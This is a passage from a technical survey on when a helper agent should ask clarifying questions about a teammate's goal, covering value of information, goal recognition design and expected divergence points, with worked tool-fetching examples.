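Sometimes this leads to the wrong decision. For example, four equally likely workstations might be arranged in two rows and two columns. The two whose row and column numbers match need tool 1, and the other two need tool 2. As before, fetching the wrong tool wastes 10 steps, so a fetcher that guesses loses 5 steps on average.

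An answer to either "Which row?" or "Which column?" alone leaves two possible stations, one for each tool, so the fetcher still loses 5 steps on average. Each question is therefore worth nothing by itself, but the two answers together identify the station and are worth 5 steps. If each question takes one step, asking both has a net value of 3 steps. A fetcher that looks only one question ahead values each question at zero, so it asks neither and guesses.

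Information gain about the goal would have done better here, since each question gives a full bit. Information gain about the tool fails just as value does. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the same structure, the logical operation "exclusive or", as its counterexample. Either input alone gives no information about the result, but both together give one bit.

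A question can be worth more after others have been answered. If each observation instead helped less than the one before, a learner that always took the best next observation would get at least 63% of the greatest value possible from the same number of observations. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information does not always diminish this way, because a decision-maker may need several observations before it has reason to change its action.

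One answer to "Is it c?" from the worker who mishears 30% of the time was worth nothing, because a single yes wasn't enough to make the fetcher switch tools. Two yeses are enough if the errors are independent, because they raise the probability of c to 0.58. A second answer therefore adds 0.26 steps of value, a third adds 0.21 and a fourth adds 0.16. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) describes this pattern as an S-curve, in which the value of repeated measurements can rise slowly, then faster, then level off.

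Heckerman and colleagues proposed a partial remedy. If no single test has a positive net value, their method ranks the tests by net value and then evaluates the first two together, the first three together, and so on. If any of these groups has a positive net value, the decision-maker carries out the first test and repeats the process. On the two-by-two table, the method shows that the row and column questions are worth asking as a pair. It can still miss a good plan because it doesn't consider every order or combination.

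Heckerman and colleagues also cite evidence that looking one step ahead is often good enough. An early study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease found that doing so caused no significant loss of accuracy, and a later analysis proved it optimal when utility is linear and the hypothesis fully determines each test result. The fetcher's table seems to contradict that proof, since the station determines both answers and the loss is a plain count of steps. But their model has only two hypotheses, so an answer that the hypothesis fully determines either identifies the true one or reveals nothing, and no questions can help only in combination.

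### A better question

The fetcher had trouble partly because it could ask only about rows and columns. The standard query, "Is your goal in this set?", lets it ask about any set of stations. The two stations on the diagonal are the ones that need tool 1, so either answer to "Is it on the diagonal?" settles which tool to take. This question alone is worth 5 steps and takes one step to ask, so its net value is 4, which is higher than that of the pair of questions. One-step lookahead finds it.

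This works whenever there are only two actions to choose between, because the fetcher can ask whether the goal is one of those for which the first action is right. Even with more actions, if the fetcher can ask about any set of goals and knowing the goal would help at all, some single question has a positive value. There must be a goal for which the fetcher's present choice is a mistake, and it can ask about that goal alone.

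An answer can be useful and still save fewer steps than the question takes. If eight stations are equally likely, each needs a different tool, and a wrong tool wastes 10 steps, the fetcher loses 8.75 steps on average by guessing. Asking one yes-or-no question about a set of stations reduces that loss by 1.25 steps. If each question takes 1.5 steps, a fetcher that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing. But three questions that each halve the list would identify the station in 4.5 steps, for a net saving of 4.25. The three answers are worth 1.25, 2.5 and 5 steps in turn, and the early ones are useful mainly because they make the last one possible.

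One-step lookahead also doesn't show which question to ask first in this example. Asking about one station is worth 1.25 steps, the same as asking about four, although it may take seven single-station questions to find the right one. Information gain does differ, at 0.54 bits for one station and 1 bit for four. Golovin and colleagues report a guarantee for tasks like this, where the learner must identify the goal exactly and the answers contain no errors. If the learner always picks the question with the most information gain per step spent asking, the expected number of steps it spends asking is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p is the probability of the least likely goal. For eight equally likely stations, that is about 3.1 times. Searching for a good set of stations to ask about, when there are many, is a separate problem.

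### Planning over beliefs

To value a question exactly, the learner has to consider everything it might do after the answer, including asking again and watching the worker for a while. The model for this is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the single-agent relative of the Dec-POMDP. The hidden part here is the worker's goal. Let J(s, b) be the lowest expected cost of finishing the episode from state s with belief b. It is zero once the episode is over, and otherwise it is the lower of two quantities:

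- the best physical action: min over *a* of [1 + Σ P(o | s, b, a) J(s_o, b_o)];
- the best question: min over *q* of [c(q) + Σ P(y | b, q) J(s, b_y)].

In the first quantity, o is the step the worker takes while the fetcher acts, s_o is the resulting state, and b_o is the belief after seeing that step. In the second, c(q) is the cost of asking question q. A question changes only the belief, while a physical action usually changes both the state and the belief. The learner asks whenever the second quantity is lower. One-step lookahead uses nearly the same formula, but replaces J(s, b_y) with the cost of acting on the answer without asking more questions.

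Solving the table of four stations this way means working backwards. The counts here include only the steps lost to questions and mistakes. After the row and column answers, the fetcher loses nothing more. After the row answer alone, it can guess and lose 5 steps or ask about the column and lose 1, so J is 1. At the start, it can guess and lose 5 steps, or ask about the row and lose 1 step then and 1 more later, for a total of 2. Under the exact plan, the fetcher therefore asks both questions. If the worker's next step were going to show its row while the fetcher was still walking to the toolbox, the exact plan would be to keep walking and ask only about the column, losing 1 step in total.

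This quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. Macke and colleagues placed 50 stations on a 20 × 20 grid, where the fetcher may end up with any of about 1.1 × 10^15 sets of remaining goals, and the two agents can be in any of 160,000 pairs of positions for each set.

Better algorithms can avoid only some of this work. Golovin and colleagues cite a proof that minimizing the total cost of the tests needed to identify a hypothesis is NP-hard, even when the tests are error-free, and so is guaranteeing a cost within any factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Krause and Guestrin found efficient exact methods for choosing observations when the unknown quantities form a chain, such as temperatures at successive times, but their hardness results make such methods unlikely for more complex structures. When people state their goals in ordinary language, the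 learner can't list all the possible goals, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one step ahead, which they name as a limitation of their method.

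## When to ask: the steps at which an answer can still matter

Exact planning is impractical on large grids, so Mirsky and colleagues start with the easier problem of finding the steps at which an answer could change what the learner does. At every other step, the learner can act without asking.

### Why asking at once is wasteful

Mirsky and colleagues show that asking at the very beginning is often a mistake, even if the domain has a positive query potential and every question takes one step. The fetcher would know the goal for the whole episode, but if the toolbox is five moves away, an answer on step 1 changes nothing until step 6, and by then the worker's own five moves may have revealed the goal.

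The fetcher loses nothing here by waiting to ask its questions. It could ask them all at the start, or it could walk to the toolbox first and then ask only the ones whose answers it can't already work out. Neither agent moves during a question, so in both cases the worker has made the same five moves by the time the fetcher is ready to pick up a tool. Waiting doesn't add any questions, so the fetcher picks up the tool no later than if it had asked at the start.

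How much this saves depends on what the fetcher can ask. If it can ask "What is your goal?" in one step, asking too early wastes at most one step. If it can only ask whether the goal is in a given set, it may need several questions, and watching first can make most of them unnecessary.

The argument assumes that a question carries the same penalty whenever the fetcher asks it, which may not hold for people. In the experiment by Mannem and colleagues, participants found the robot significantly more distracting than in the round without questions only when it asked from five metres away. The researchers suggest that a robot should ask while it is close to the person, even if the question may prove unnecessary.

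The learner also needs useful work that doesn't depend on the goal. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that clarifying the goal helped software agents only during about the first 10% of a long task, so they may have little such work.

### How long two goals can look the same

To decide how long to wait, the learner has to know how long the worker's goal can stay unclear. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of this, *worst-case distinctiveness*. For two goals, it is the largest number of steps for which an optimal plan for one can look the same as an optimal plan for the other.

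Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. A passenger on a shortest route to either gate can walk straight ahead for up to four steps before having to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. This is an upper limit. Many passengers will reveal their gate earlier by turning sooner, and an observer who has seen five steps always knows the gate.

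Keren and colleagues wanted to redesign such places. In the airport, one well-placed barrier cuts the value from 4 to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. A fetcher can't redesign its surroundings, but it can use the same value to decide when to ask questions. Like the tool fetching domain, the measure assumes optimal planning, deterministic actions and full observability.

On an open grid where agents move up, down, left or right, worst-case distinctiveness depends on just three distances:

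(distance from worker to *i* + distance from worker to *j* − distance from *i* to *j*) / 2.

For rooms A and B in the physician's first example, the distances are 5, 7 and 4, which gives (5 + 7 − 4) / 2 = 4. This matches the case in which the physician keeps walking east and reveals the room only on the fifth step. For rooms A and C, the distances are 5, 3 and 8, which gives 0, so the first step always distinguishes them. The value cannot exceed the distance to the nearer goal, because a shortest route to that goal ends there.

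Buildings with walls, and tasks other than walking, need a more general method. Keren and colleagues solve one planning problem for each pair of goals. The planner controls two imaginary agents that start together and head for different goals, and it gets a small discount for every step they take together, so it keeps them together for as long as it can. The number of shared steps is the worst-case distinctiveness. The discounts must add up to less than one step, or the planner might take a detour to collect more of them. In the airport, any discount below one sixth of a step works.

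On a set of grid navigation problems, this method was about 50 times faster than a breadth-first search through the shared beginnings of plans. This speed is useful because 400 stations make 79,800 pairs.

### The three zones

Mirsky and colleagues apply this measure to both agents. They write wcd_T(*i*, *j*) for the teammate's value for goals *i* and *j*. The learner's value, wcd_A(*i*, *j*), compares the plans it would follow to help with *i* and with *j*. The researchers then define three sets of time steps for each pair of goals:

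- The *zone of information* is Z_I(*i*, *j*) = {*t* : *t* ≤ wcd_T(*i*, *j*)}. During these steps, the teammate may not yet have shown which of the two goals it has, so an answer can still tell the learner something.
- The *zone of branching* is Z_B(*i*, *j*) = {*t* : *t* ≥ wcd_A(*i*, *j*)}. During these steps, the learner's best action may depend on which goal it is.
- The *zone of querying* is the overlap, Z_Q(*i*, *j*) = Z_I(*i*, *j*) ∩ Z_B(*i*, *j*).

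The *critical querying point* is the first step in the zone of querying. If the zone is empty, it is set to −1, and the learner never needs to ask about that pair.

In a university news article by Schiff, Reuth Mirsky calls the steps when a robot should consider asking "the window in the middle". The article gives the example of a robot that routinely checks the inventory at a certain time. It has no reason to ask each time because it already knows what to do.

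The worker's value counts the steps that look the same, so the zone of information ends with the last of them. The zone of branching should begin with the first step on which the learner's plans differ. In the example below, the fetcher's plans share five moves, but Mirsky and colleagues give its value as 6, the step on which it picks up a tool.

### An example with three stations

The example has one toolbox and three stations. The fetcher has to go to the toolbox first, so its value is 6 for every pair of stations. The worker's values differ.

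| Stations | Worker's value | Fetcher's value | Zone of querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 6 | steps 6 to 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 6 | none |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 6 | none |

Only stations 1 and 2 have a zone of querying, and their critical querying point is step 6. Asking about station 3 never helps because, as Macke and colleagues explain, the worker has already reached or passed it by the time the fetcher gets to the toolbox. In the worst case, the worker's first five steps fit both station 2 and station 3, so the fetcher arrives without knowing which one is the worker's goal. But the worker's sixth step will show which it is, and asking on step 6 would take just as long as watching that step.

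Stations 1 and 2 are different because a worker on the least revealing route doesn't show which one it is heading for until its tenth step. A fetcher that knew the goal would pick up the tool on step 6. If it can ask "What is your goal?" once, its delay depends on when it asks:

| Question asked on step | Tool picked up on step | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 9 | 3 |
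| 9 | 10 | 4 |
| never | 11 | 5 |

The zone ends at step 9 because a question on step 10 would also mean picking up the tool on step 11. Compared with asking on step 6 on this route, asking on step 9 loses three more steps, and never asking loses four more. Asking too early wastes only one step, and only if the worker was going to reveal its goal in time. A designer who isn't sure where the zone begins should therefore choose an earlier step, as long as one question is enough to identify the goal.

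The zones also depend on where the toolbox is. If it were two moves away, the fetcher's value would be 3. Each pair of stations would then have a zone of querying: steps 3 to 9 for 1 and 2, step 3 for 1 and 3, and steps 3 to 5 for 2 and 3. If the toolbox were nine or more moves away, no pair would have a zone, so the fetcher should never ask.

The same reasoning works without tools. Macke and colleagues describe a task in which two agents have to cover different goals, so the learner wants the one its teammate doesn't choose. The teammate may not reveal its choice until its fifth step. From one square, the learner's routes to the two goals diverge at step 4, so it may need to ask. If it starts three columns further away, the routes diverge at step 7, and it can wait.

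### Questions about sets of goals

For a question about a set of goals G′, Mirsky and colleagues find the zone of querying in four steps.

1. Calculate wcd_T and wcd_A for every pair of goals.
2. Take all the pairs with one goal inside G′ and one outside, and start the zone of branching at their lowest wcd_A.
3. End the zone of information at the highest wcd_T among the same pairs.
4. Take the overlap of the two zones. Its first step is the critical querying point for G′, or −1 if there is no overlap.

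The learner waits until the earliest critical querying point of any set, then asks about a set that has that point. In the three-station example, "Is it station 1?" separates station 1 from stations 2 and 3. The worker's higher value for these two pairs is 9, so the question's zone runs from step 6 to step 9. "Is it station 3?" separates station 3 from stations 1 and 2. The higher value for these pairs is 5, so this question has no zone.

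The method can take the start of the zone from one pair and the end from another, even if neither pair qualifies on the steps in between. Suppose there are two toolboxes, with the tools for stations a and b in one and the tool for station c in the other. The question "Is it a?" separates two pairs:

- a and b can look the same until step 8, and the fetcher's plans for them differ from step 10;
- a and c can look the same until step 3, and the fetcher's plans for them differ from step 2.

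On their own, a and b have no zone of querying, and a and c have one on steps 2 and 3. The method takes the start of the combined zone, step 2, from the second pair and the end, step 8, from the first. A question on any of steps 4 to 8 wastes a step. The worker's actions will distinguish a from c by its fourth step. They may not distinguish a from b until its ninth, but the fetcher doesn't need to know that until step 10.

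In this case, the critical querying point is step 2 under either calculation, so the error affects only a fetcher that asks later or keeps asking. The error is more serious if the plans for a and c start to differ at step 5 instead of step 2. Then neither pair has a zone of querying, but the method still finds one from step 5 to step 8. As a result, the fetcher asks at step 5 for no benefit.

This can't happen with a single toolbox where each station needs its own tool. The fetcher's plans for any two stations differ from the moment it picks up a tool, so every pair has the same zone of branching, B. If I₁, I₂ and so on are the zones of information for the pairs, then

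(I₁ ∪ I₂ ∪ …) ∩ B = (I₁ ∩ B) ∪ (I₂ ∩ B) ∪ …

The left side is what the method calculates, and the right side is what it should calculate. All useful questions also have the same critical querying point, so the fetcher doesn't have to search an enormous number of sets to find the earliest such point.

With several toolboxes, the designer can fix the problem by finding the zone of querying for each pair and then combining the zones. The later planner by Macke and colleagues also works pair by pair, and considers a question only if the current step is in the zone of querying for at least one pair of goals.

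### Testing the zones

Mirsky and colleagues first tested when to ask, using the three-station example. They went through every shortest route the worker could take and let the fetcher ask "What is your goal?" at different steps. The fetcher could ask only once, and only if the worker's goal was still unclear. If it reached the toolbox without knowing which tool to take, it waited. They recorded the fetcher's average and longest times to reach the right station.

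When the goal was station 1 or 2, the longest time was the same for every question up to step 6, then rose the later the fetcher asked. The average time was lowest when it asked on step 6. Earlier questions were sometimes unnecessary because the worker would have revealed its goal in time, and later ones could leave the fetcher waiting at the toolbox. Never asking could be even faster if the worker's route revealed its goal, but the times varied widely and the worst were long. When the goal was station 3, asking didn't help at any step.

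An unsure fetcher does slightly better by holding a random tool in the meantime than by just waiting, which the researchers describe as its best option. The test therefore somewhat overstates the harm of asking late or not at all.

They then varied the question on the same example. The fetcher could ask one question, either the open one or whether the goal was a particular station, on the first step or at the critical querying point. The open question, the question about station 1 and the question about station 2 gave the best results, all when asked at the critical querying point. Each of them distinguishes station 1 from station 2, the pair that can look the same for longest. The open question had no advantage over the other two because there was little else left to find out by step 6.

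The largest test used the 100 random layouts with 400 stations on a 50 × 50 grid, and the worker's station and route were also random. One fetcher never asked questions. The others asked about random halves of the remaining goals, starting on the first step, on a random step, or when they reached the toolbox, which was the start of the zone of querying. For each starting point, one fetcher asked a single question and another asked at every step until the goal was clear.

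The fetcher that started at the zone of querying and kept asking did best, averaging 3.65 steps more than a perfect plan, compared with 7.25 for the best fetcher that did not use the zones. Its advantage over each of the other strategies was statistically significant. Perfect plans took 65 steps on average, so better timing halved the steps lost to not knowing the goal but shortened the whole episode by only about 5%.

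Most of the gain came from watching the worker while the fetcher walked to the toolbox. A fetcher that starts asking on the first step needs an average of 8.7 questions to find one of 400 equally likely stations, and loses a step for each. The zone-based fetcher starts asking when it reaches the toolbox and asks at every step until it knows the goal. It lost 3.65 steps, one for each question, so watching the worker had reduced the number of questions by about five.

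These results are good evidence against asking at the start, but they don't show how the zone-based method compares with a more capable planner, because none of the competing fetchers calculated the value of a question. The layouts also suited the zone-based method. The blocks of four stations made watching without asking slow, and the single toolbox avoided the problem with combining pairs.

### Is the critical querying point the best time to ask?

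In a footnote, Mirsky and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their rule is optimal for questions about sets of goals when all goals are equally likely. They say it may not be optimal otherwise.

The open question, "What is your goal?", is the easier case. Suppose asking it takes one step and the fetcher never picks up a tool on a guess. If the fetcher could pick up a tool but is still unsure which one is needed, it will lose at least one step whatever it does. Asking at that point loses exactly one step, so no other choice is better.

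With yes-or-no questions, the conjecture fails in some buildings. For example, a physician walks five steps down a corridor to a junction, with one room to the left, one to the right, and two straight ahead. The path to the two rooms ahead forks again, and the physician's tenth step shows which of them is the goal. All four rooms are equally likely to be the goal, and the robot reaches the toolbox after five moves. The two rooms ahead have a zone of querying from step 6 to step 9, so under the rule the robot asks on step 6.

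If the robot asks about two of the rooms, two remain possible whatever the answer is. It then needs another step, either to ask again or to watch the physician's next move, so it loses two steps. Asking about one of the rooms ahead is slightly better and loses 1.75 steps on average. Waiting on step 6 is better still. Half the time, the physician turns left or right and the robot has lost only one step. Otherwise, the robot asks which of the two rooms ahead it is and loses two steps, so the average loss is 1.5 steps.

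Waiting is better here because the physician's next step is likely to reveal more than the answer to any single yes-or-no question. The zones don't reflect this because they measure how long two goals can look the same, but not how likely that is. Macke and colleagues criticise them because the least revealing route may be very uncommon, and a learner that plans its questions around it can end up asking for answers it would probably have got by watching.

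## How long watching is expected to take

The least revealing route can be rare even over short distances. For rooms A and B in the physician's first example, it goes four squares east before turning. Only 1 of the 5 shortest routes to room A does this, and only 1 of the 35 to room B. Such routes are much rarer over longer distances. Suppose two rooms are both ten columns east of the physician, one ten rows north and the other ten rows south. The physician may not reveal which room they are heading for until the eleventh step, but only 1 in 184,756 shortest routes to either room takes that long. Averaged over all the shortest routes, the physician has revealed the room after 1.9 steps.

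The worst case is still the usual measure in goal recognition design. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) applies it to agents that plan badly, for instance because the way they discount future rewards changes over time. The method counts the initial actions that the agent's paths to all the goals have in common. If an agent has only one path to each goal, its worst case is also its average. The two differ when the teammate has several routes to choose from, as it usually does on an open grid.

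### The divergence point

Macke and colleagues replace the worst case with an average. Suppose the teammate follows policy π₂ and the learner wants to know how long it could mistake this for policy π₁. Let Tr be a trace, meaning the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The *divergence point* is the first step on which the teammate does something that π₁ would never do:

dp(π₁ | Tr) = min{t : π₁(a_t | s_t) = 0}.

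The *expected divergence point*, or EDP, is the average of this over all the traces that π₂ can produce from state s, weighted by their probabilities:

EDP(s, π₁ | π₂) = E[dp(π₁ | Tr)], with Tr drawn from π₂.

The policy after the bar is the one the teammate really follows.

Room A is four columns east of the physician and one row north, and room B is four columns east and three rows south. A step east is consistent with heading to either room, so the divergence point is the physician's first step north or south. If the physician picks evenly among the shortest routes, the probabilities are as follows.

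| Divergence point | Physician bound for A | Physician bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/5 | 15/35 |
| Step 2 | 1/5 | 10/35 |
| Step 3 | 1/5 | 6/35 |
| Step 4 | 1/5 | 3/35 |
| Step 5 | 1/5 | 1/35 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The worst-case distinctiveness of A and B is 4, but the latest possible divergence point is step 5 because the divergence point includes the step that reveals the goal.

The measure depends on which room the physician is heading for. A physician heading for A takes only one step north, which is as likely to come last as first. One heading for B takes three steps south, and at least one of them usually comes early. Worst-case distinctiveness has a single value for the pair, so it doesn't reflect this difference. A robot that assigns both rooms equal probability should expect to watch for 2.5 steps.

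The measure counts two policies as diverging only when the teammate takes an action that is impossible under one of them. After four steps east, a robot that uses the full Bayesian update is already 88% sure of room A, but the two policies have not yet diverged. The measure therefore suits a fetcher that only rules goals out, like the one in the experiments by Macke and colleagues. It overstates how long a learner has to watch if being fairly sure is enough.

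### A shortcut for open grids

Suppose the teammate's route consists of *k* steps that fit both goals and *m* steps that fit only its own, and every order of these steps is equally likely. Then

EDP = 1 + k/(m + 1).

This is because the *m* revealing steps divide the route into *m* + 1 gaps, counting the two ends. Each shared step is equally likely to fall into any gap, so on average *k*/(*m* + 1) of them come before the first revealing step. Counting that revealing step gives a total of 1 + *k*/(*m* + 1). For room A, *k* is 4 and *m* is 1, which gives 1 + 4/2 = 3 steps. For room B, *k* is also 4 but *m* is 3, which gives 1 + 4/4 = 2 steps.

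The shortcut works only if the first revealing step identifies the goal, no matter when it comes. It fails if room B is three rows north instead of three rows south, because room A then lies on a shortest route to B. A physician going to A takes only steps that someone going to B might also take, until they stop at A on the sixth step. A physician going to B reveals the goal with their second step north, which comes on step 4 on average. The expected divergence points are therefore 6 for A and 4 for B.

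### What the learner has to know about the teammate

The expected divergence point depends on whether the physician chooses evenly among whole routes or among next steps. A physician bound for A who picks evenly among the routes starts east four times out of five. One who tosses a coin at every square where both directions are still on a shortest route starts east only half the time. With coin tosses, the expected divergence point is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.94, for either room. The difference between A and B disappears, and the value for A falls by more than a third, although the possible routes are unchanged.

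A real physician may have a firmer habit, such as always walking to the end of a corridor before turning. The divergence point would then be step 5 every time. The average is useful only if the learner has the right probabilities, and Macke and colleagues list as a limitation that the learner must perfectly know the teammate's policy for each goal. For worst-case distinctiveness, the learner only has to know which routes are possible.

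Teammates who sometimes take a longer route need a different model. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, built one for a helper that watches and never asks. An actor in their grid world collects keys and opens doors on its way to a goal. For each possible subtask, such as picking up a certain key, the helper calculates how many steps longer the actor's route is than the shortest one. It gives the subtask a weight of e^(−Δd), where Δd is the number of extra steps. If the actor is on a shortest route to one subtask and two steps out of its way for another, the two get likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.12. In one example, the helper's belief in the true goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.8 within a few steps. The helper then opens a door in advance, which shortens the actor's journey from 17 steps to 11.

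This kind of model can handle a physician who first goes west for a coffee, because a detour makes room A less likely without ruling it out. But if every action has some probability under every goal, π₁(a | s) is never zero, so there is no divergence point. To use both ideas, a designer would have to redefine divergence, for example as the step at which the rival goal's probability falls below 5%.

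### Calculating the expectation

On a grid with walls, or in a task other than walking, the learner can calculate the expected divergence point with a Bellman equation, a recursive equation that covers one step of the teammate's behaviour at a time.

1. The teammate, following π₂, takes an action in state s. If π₁ would never take that action, the divergence point is 1.
2. If π₁ might take it too, the teammate has used one step and is now in a new state s′. The expected total is 1 + EDP(s′, π₁ | π₂).
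3. Weight each case by its probability and add them up.

Let A₁(s) be the set of actions that π₁ might take in s. The result is

EDP(s, π₁ | π₂) = [1 − Σ π₂(a | s)] + Σ π₂(a | s) Σ T(s, a, s′) [1 + EDP(s′, π₁ | π₂)],

where the sums over *a* include only the actions in A₁(s). The first bracket is the probability of diverging at once. Every case uses up one step, so the equation simplifies to

EDP(s, π₁ | π₂) = 1 + Σ π₂(a | s) Σ T(s, a, s′) EDP(s′, π₁ | π₂).

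In the physician's case, the only shared action is a step east. With *k* steps east and *m* steps north or south still to go, a physician who picks evenly among the routes goes east next with probability k/(k + m). Writing E(k, m) for the expected divergence point,

E(k, m) = 1 + [k/(k + m)] E(k − 1, m), with E(0, m) = 1.

Working backwards from the column where the physician has to turn gives these values:

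| Steps east still to go | Bound for A | Bound for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

The last row agrees with the shortcut. The other rows show how much longer the robot should expect to watch if the physician has already gone some way east without turning.

A general program may not have a suitable order for working through the states, so it can use *policy evaluation*, a standard algorithm that starts with a guess for every state, such as zero. In each sweep through the states, it puts the current values into the right-hand side of the equation and stores the results as the new values. It stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance during a sweep. For a physician at the starting square who is heading for A, successive sweeps give 1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.8 and 3. Each sweep takes one more step of the future into account,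 and a sixth changes nothing.

The number of calculations grows quickly because the order of the goals matters. With 50 stations there are 2,450 ordered pairs, and on a 20 × 20 grid each pair needs a value for 400 squares, which makes 980,000 values for the worker alone. Macke and colleagues call the calculation computationally demanding and suggest that reinforcement learning could estimate the values more efficiently, perhaps from observations of the teammate. That would also reduce the need to know the teammate's policies in advance.

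### The expected zones

The learner can now rebuild the zones from the previous section using averages instead of worst cases. Suppose the worker's true goal is g, and the fetcher has not ruled out another goal, g′.

- The *expected zone of information*, eZ_I(s, g′ | g), contains the steps up to and including the expected divergence point of the worker's policies for the two goals.
- The *expected zone of branching*, eZ_B(s, g′ | g), contains the steps from the expected divergence point of the fetcher's own policies onwards.
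- The *expected zone of querying*, eZ_Q(s, g′ | g), is the overlap.

The overlap measures how many steps the robot loses if it waits without asking, as the corridor with three rooms at the far end shows. The physician always reveals the room on step 10, and the robot could pick up a tool on step 6, so the expected zone of querying runs from step 6 to step 10. The robot loses exactly those five steps if it waits. The worst-case zone ended at step 9, but the expected zone includes step 10 because the robot loses that step too.

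The choice of inequality therefore matters. A conference poster by Macke and colleagues defines the zones with "less than" and "greater than", which leaves out both end points. Under that definition, the zone in the corridor would contain only steps 7 to 9, which would understate the loss by two steps.

### From zones to the value of a question

Macke and colleagues value a question by how much it is likely to reduce the marginal cost, the extra cost of not having known the goal from the start. Calculating that cost exactly would mean planning over beliefs, so they use a substitute. If the true goal is g, they take the expected marginal cost to be proportional to the number of steps in the union of the expected zones of querying:

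expected marginal cost for g ∝ |⋃ eZ_Q(s, g′ | g)|,

where the union runs over the other goals g′ that are still possible. The reasoning is that, on each of these steps, the fetcher needs to know the goal and probably doesn't. It stands still, and the episode gets one step longer.

They use the union because a fetcher can lose each step only once. Suppose the worker is bound for station 1, and the expected zone of querying covers steps 6 to 10 for station 2 and steps 6 and 7 for station 3. The union has five steps, since steps 6 and 7 are in both zones. If the fetcher asks "Is it station 3?" and hears no, station 2 is still possible and its zone covers all five steps, so the answer saves nothing. A no to "Is it station 2?" leaves only steps 6 and 7, which saves three steps. A yes to "Is it station 1?" saves all five.

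The fetcher doesn't know that the goal is station 1, so it repeats the calculation for every goal the worker might have. Let V(q | g) be the number of steps that the true answer to question q would remove from the union if the goal is g. The expected value of the question is

V(q) = Σ b(g) V(q | g),

and subtracting the price gives its net value. This follows the same pattern as the general value of information, except that a count of steps replaces the utilities of the fetcher's actions.

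The count equals the loss only if each step in the union delays the fetcher by exactly one step. If the count is only proportional to the loss, it can rank questions that carry the same penalty for asking, but it can't determine whether any of them is worth asking. The count also assumes that the fetcher waits when it is unsure. If two tools are equally likely and taking the wrong one wastes only 1 step, guessing loses half a step on average, however many steps the union contains. The union also stays the same size if taking the wrong tool wastes 100 steps.

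Using averages to set the limits of a zone introduces another error. Suppose the toolbox is two moves away, so the robot can pick up a tool on step 3, and the physician is heading for A. The expected divergence point is also step 3, so the expected zone contains one step. The robot loses nothing if the physician turns on step 1 or 2, but loses 1, 2 or 3 steps if the physician turns on step 3, 4 or 5. The average loss is 1.2 steps. If the physician is heading for B, the expected zone is empty, but the average loss is 0.43 steps. An early turn doesn't offset a late one, because the robot gains nothing from knowing the room before it reaches the toolbox.

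This error mostly disappears if the robot recalculates as it goes. Suppose it reaches the toolbox after the physician has taken two steps east, and it still considers both rooms equally likely. From then on, the robot loses a step for every step it watches, so its expected loss equals the expected divergence point, which is 2 steps for A and 1.5 for B, or 1.75 on average. Counting only whole steps, the zones contain two for A and one for B, an average of 1.5. Both averages are more than the one step a question takes, so the robot should ask.

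The fetcher has to treat the worker's route as random, but it can choose its own. If it has to choose between two toolboxes placed like rooms A and B, it can walk four squares east and decide on the fifth step. Averaging over all its shortest routes would put the start of the zone of branching at step 3 or even step 2, and the fetcher might then ask too early. A designer can avoid this by giving the fetcher a policy that keeps both options open for as long as possible.

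### Several goals at once

The expected divergence point compares goals in pairs, which can make watching look quicker than it is. Suppose three rooms lie to the northeast, southeast and northwest of the physician, each two columns and two rows away, and the true goal is the northeast room. A step north rules out the southeast room, and a step east rules out the northwest one. Ruling out either room takes 1.67 steps on average. But the robot has to rule out both, and the physician can't go north and east in the same step, so this takes 2.33 steps on average over the six shortest routes. Taking the union of the two zones doesn't correct this, because each zone ends at the average for its own pair.

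Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems*, found a similar fault in a worst-case measure used when actions have uncertain results. In their example with three goals, an agent can take two steps before it has to reveal its goal, but comparing the goals in pairs gives a worst case of only 1.5. They fixed this by including the set of goals that are still possible in the state.

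They also proposed an average, *expected-case distinctiveness*, four years before Macke and colleagues published theirs. It also uses a recursive equation, but it weights each action by the total probability of the goals for which that action is optimal. If rooms A and B are equally likely, a step east that is optimal for both gets twice the weight of a step north that is optimal for only one. The number of shortest routes that begin with a step east doesn't affect its weight, so the measure doesn't describe a teammate who is equally likely to pick any shortest route.

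The two averages also have different uses. Wayllace and colleagues wanted to compare ways of redesigning a building, so they needed only one number per design. In one of their grids with three goals, blocking the best single action improved the expected case from 10 to 8.9 but left the worst case at 10. A fetcher choosing a question needs a separate number for each goal the worker may have and each goal it may be mistaken for, because an answer rules out some of these mistakes but not others.

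## Which goals to ask about

The fetcher can now put a value on any question about a set of stations. But the number of possible questions roughly doubles with each extra station and reaches hundreds of trillions for 50 stations, so the fetcher has to find a good one without checking them all.

Choosing which goals to ask about would be fairly easy if the fetcher only had to identify the goal while the worker stood still. The problem would then be the game of Twenty Questions, whose best strategy comes from Huffman coding, a method of data compression. The fetcher joins the two least likely goals into a group, treats the group as a single goal, and repeats this until only one group is left. It then splits that group back into the two parts it was made from, asks which part contains the goal, and does the same with that part until one goal remains. If stations 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities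 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the fetcher joins 2 and 3 first, so the first question is "Is it station 1?" and the second, if needed, is "Is it station 2?" This takes 1.5 questions on average.

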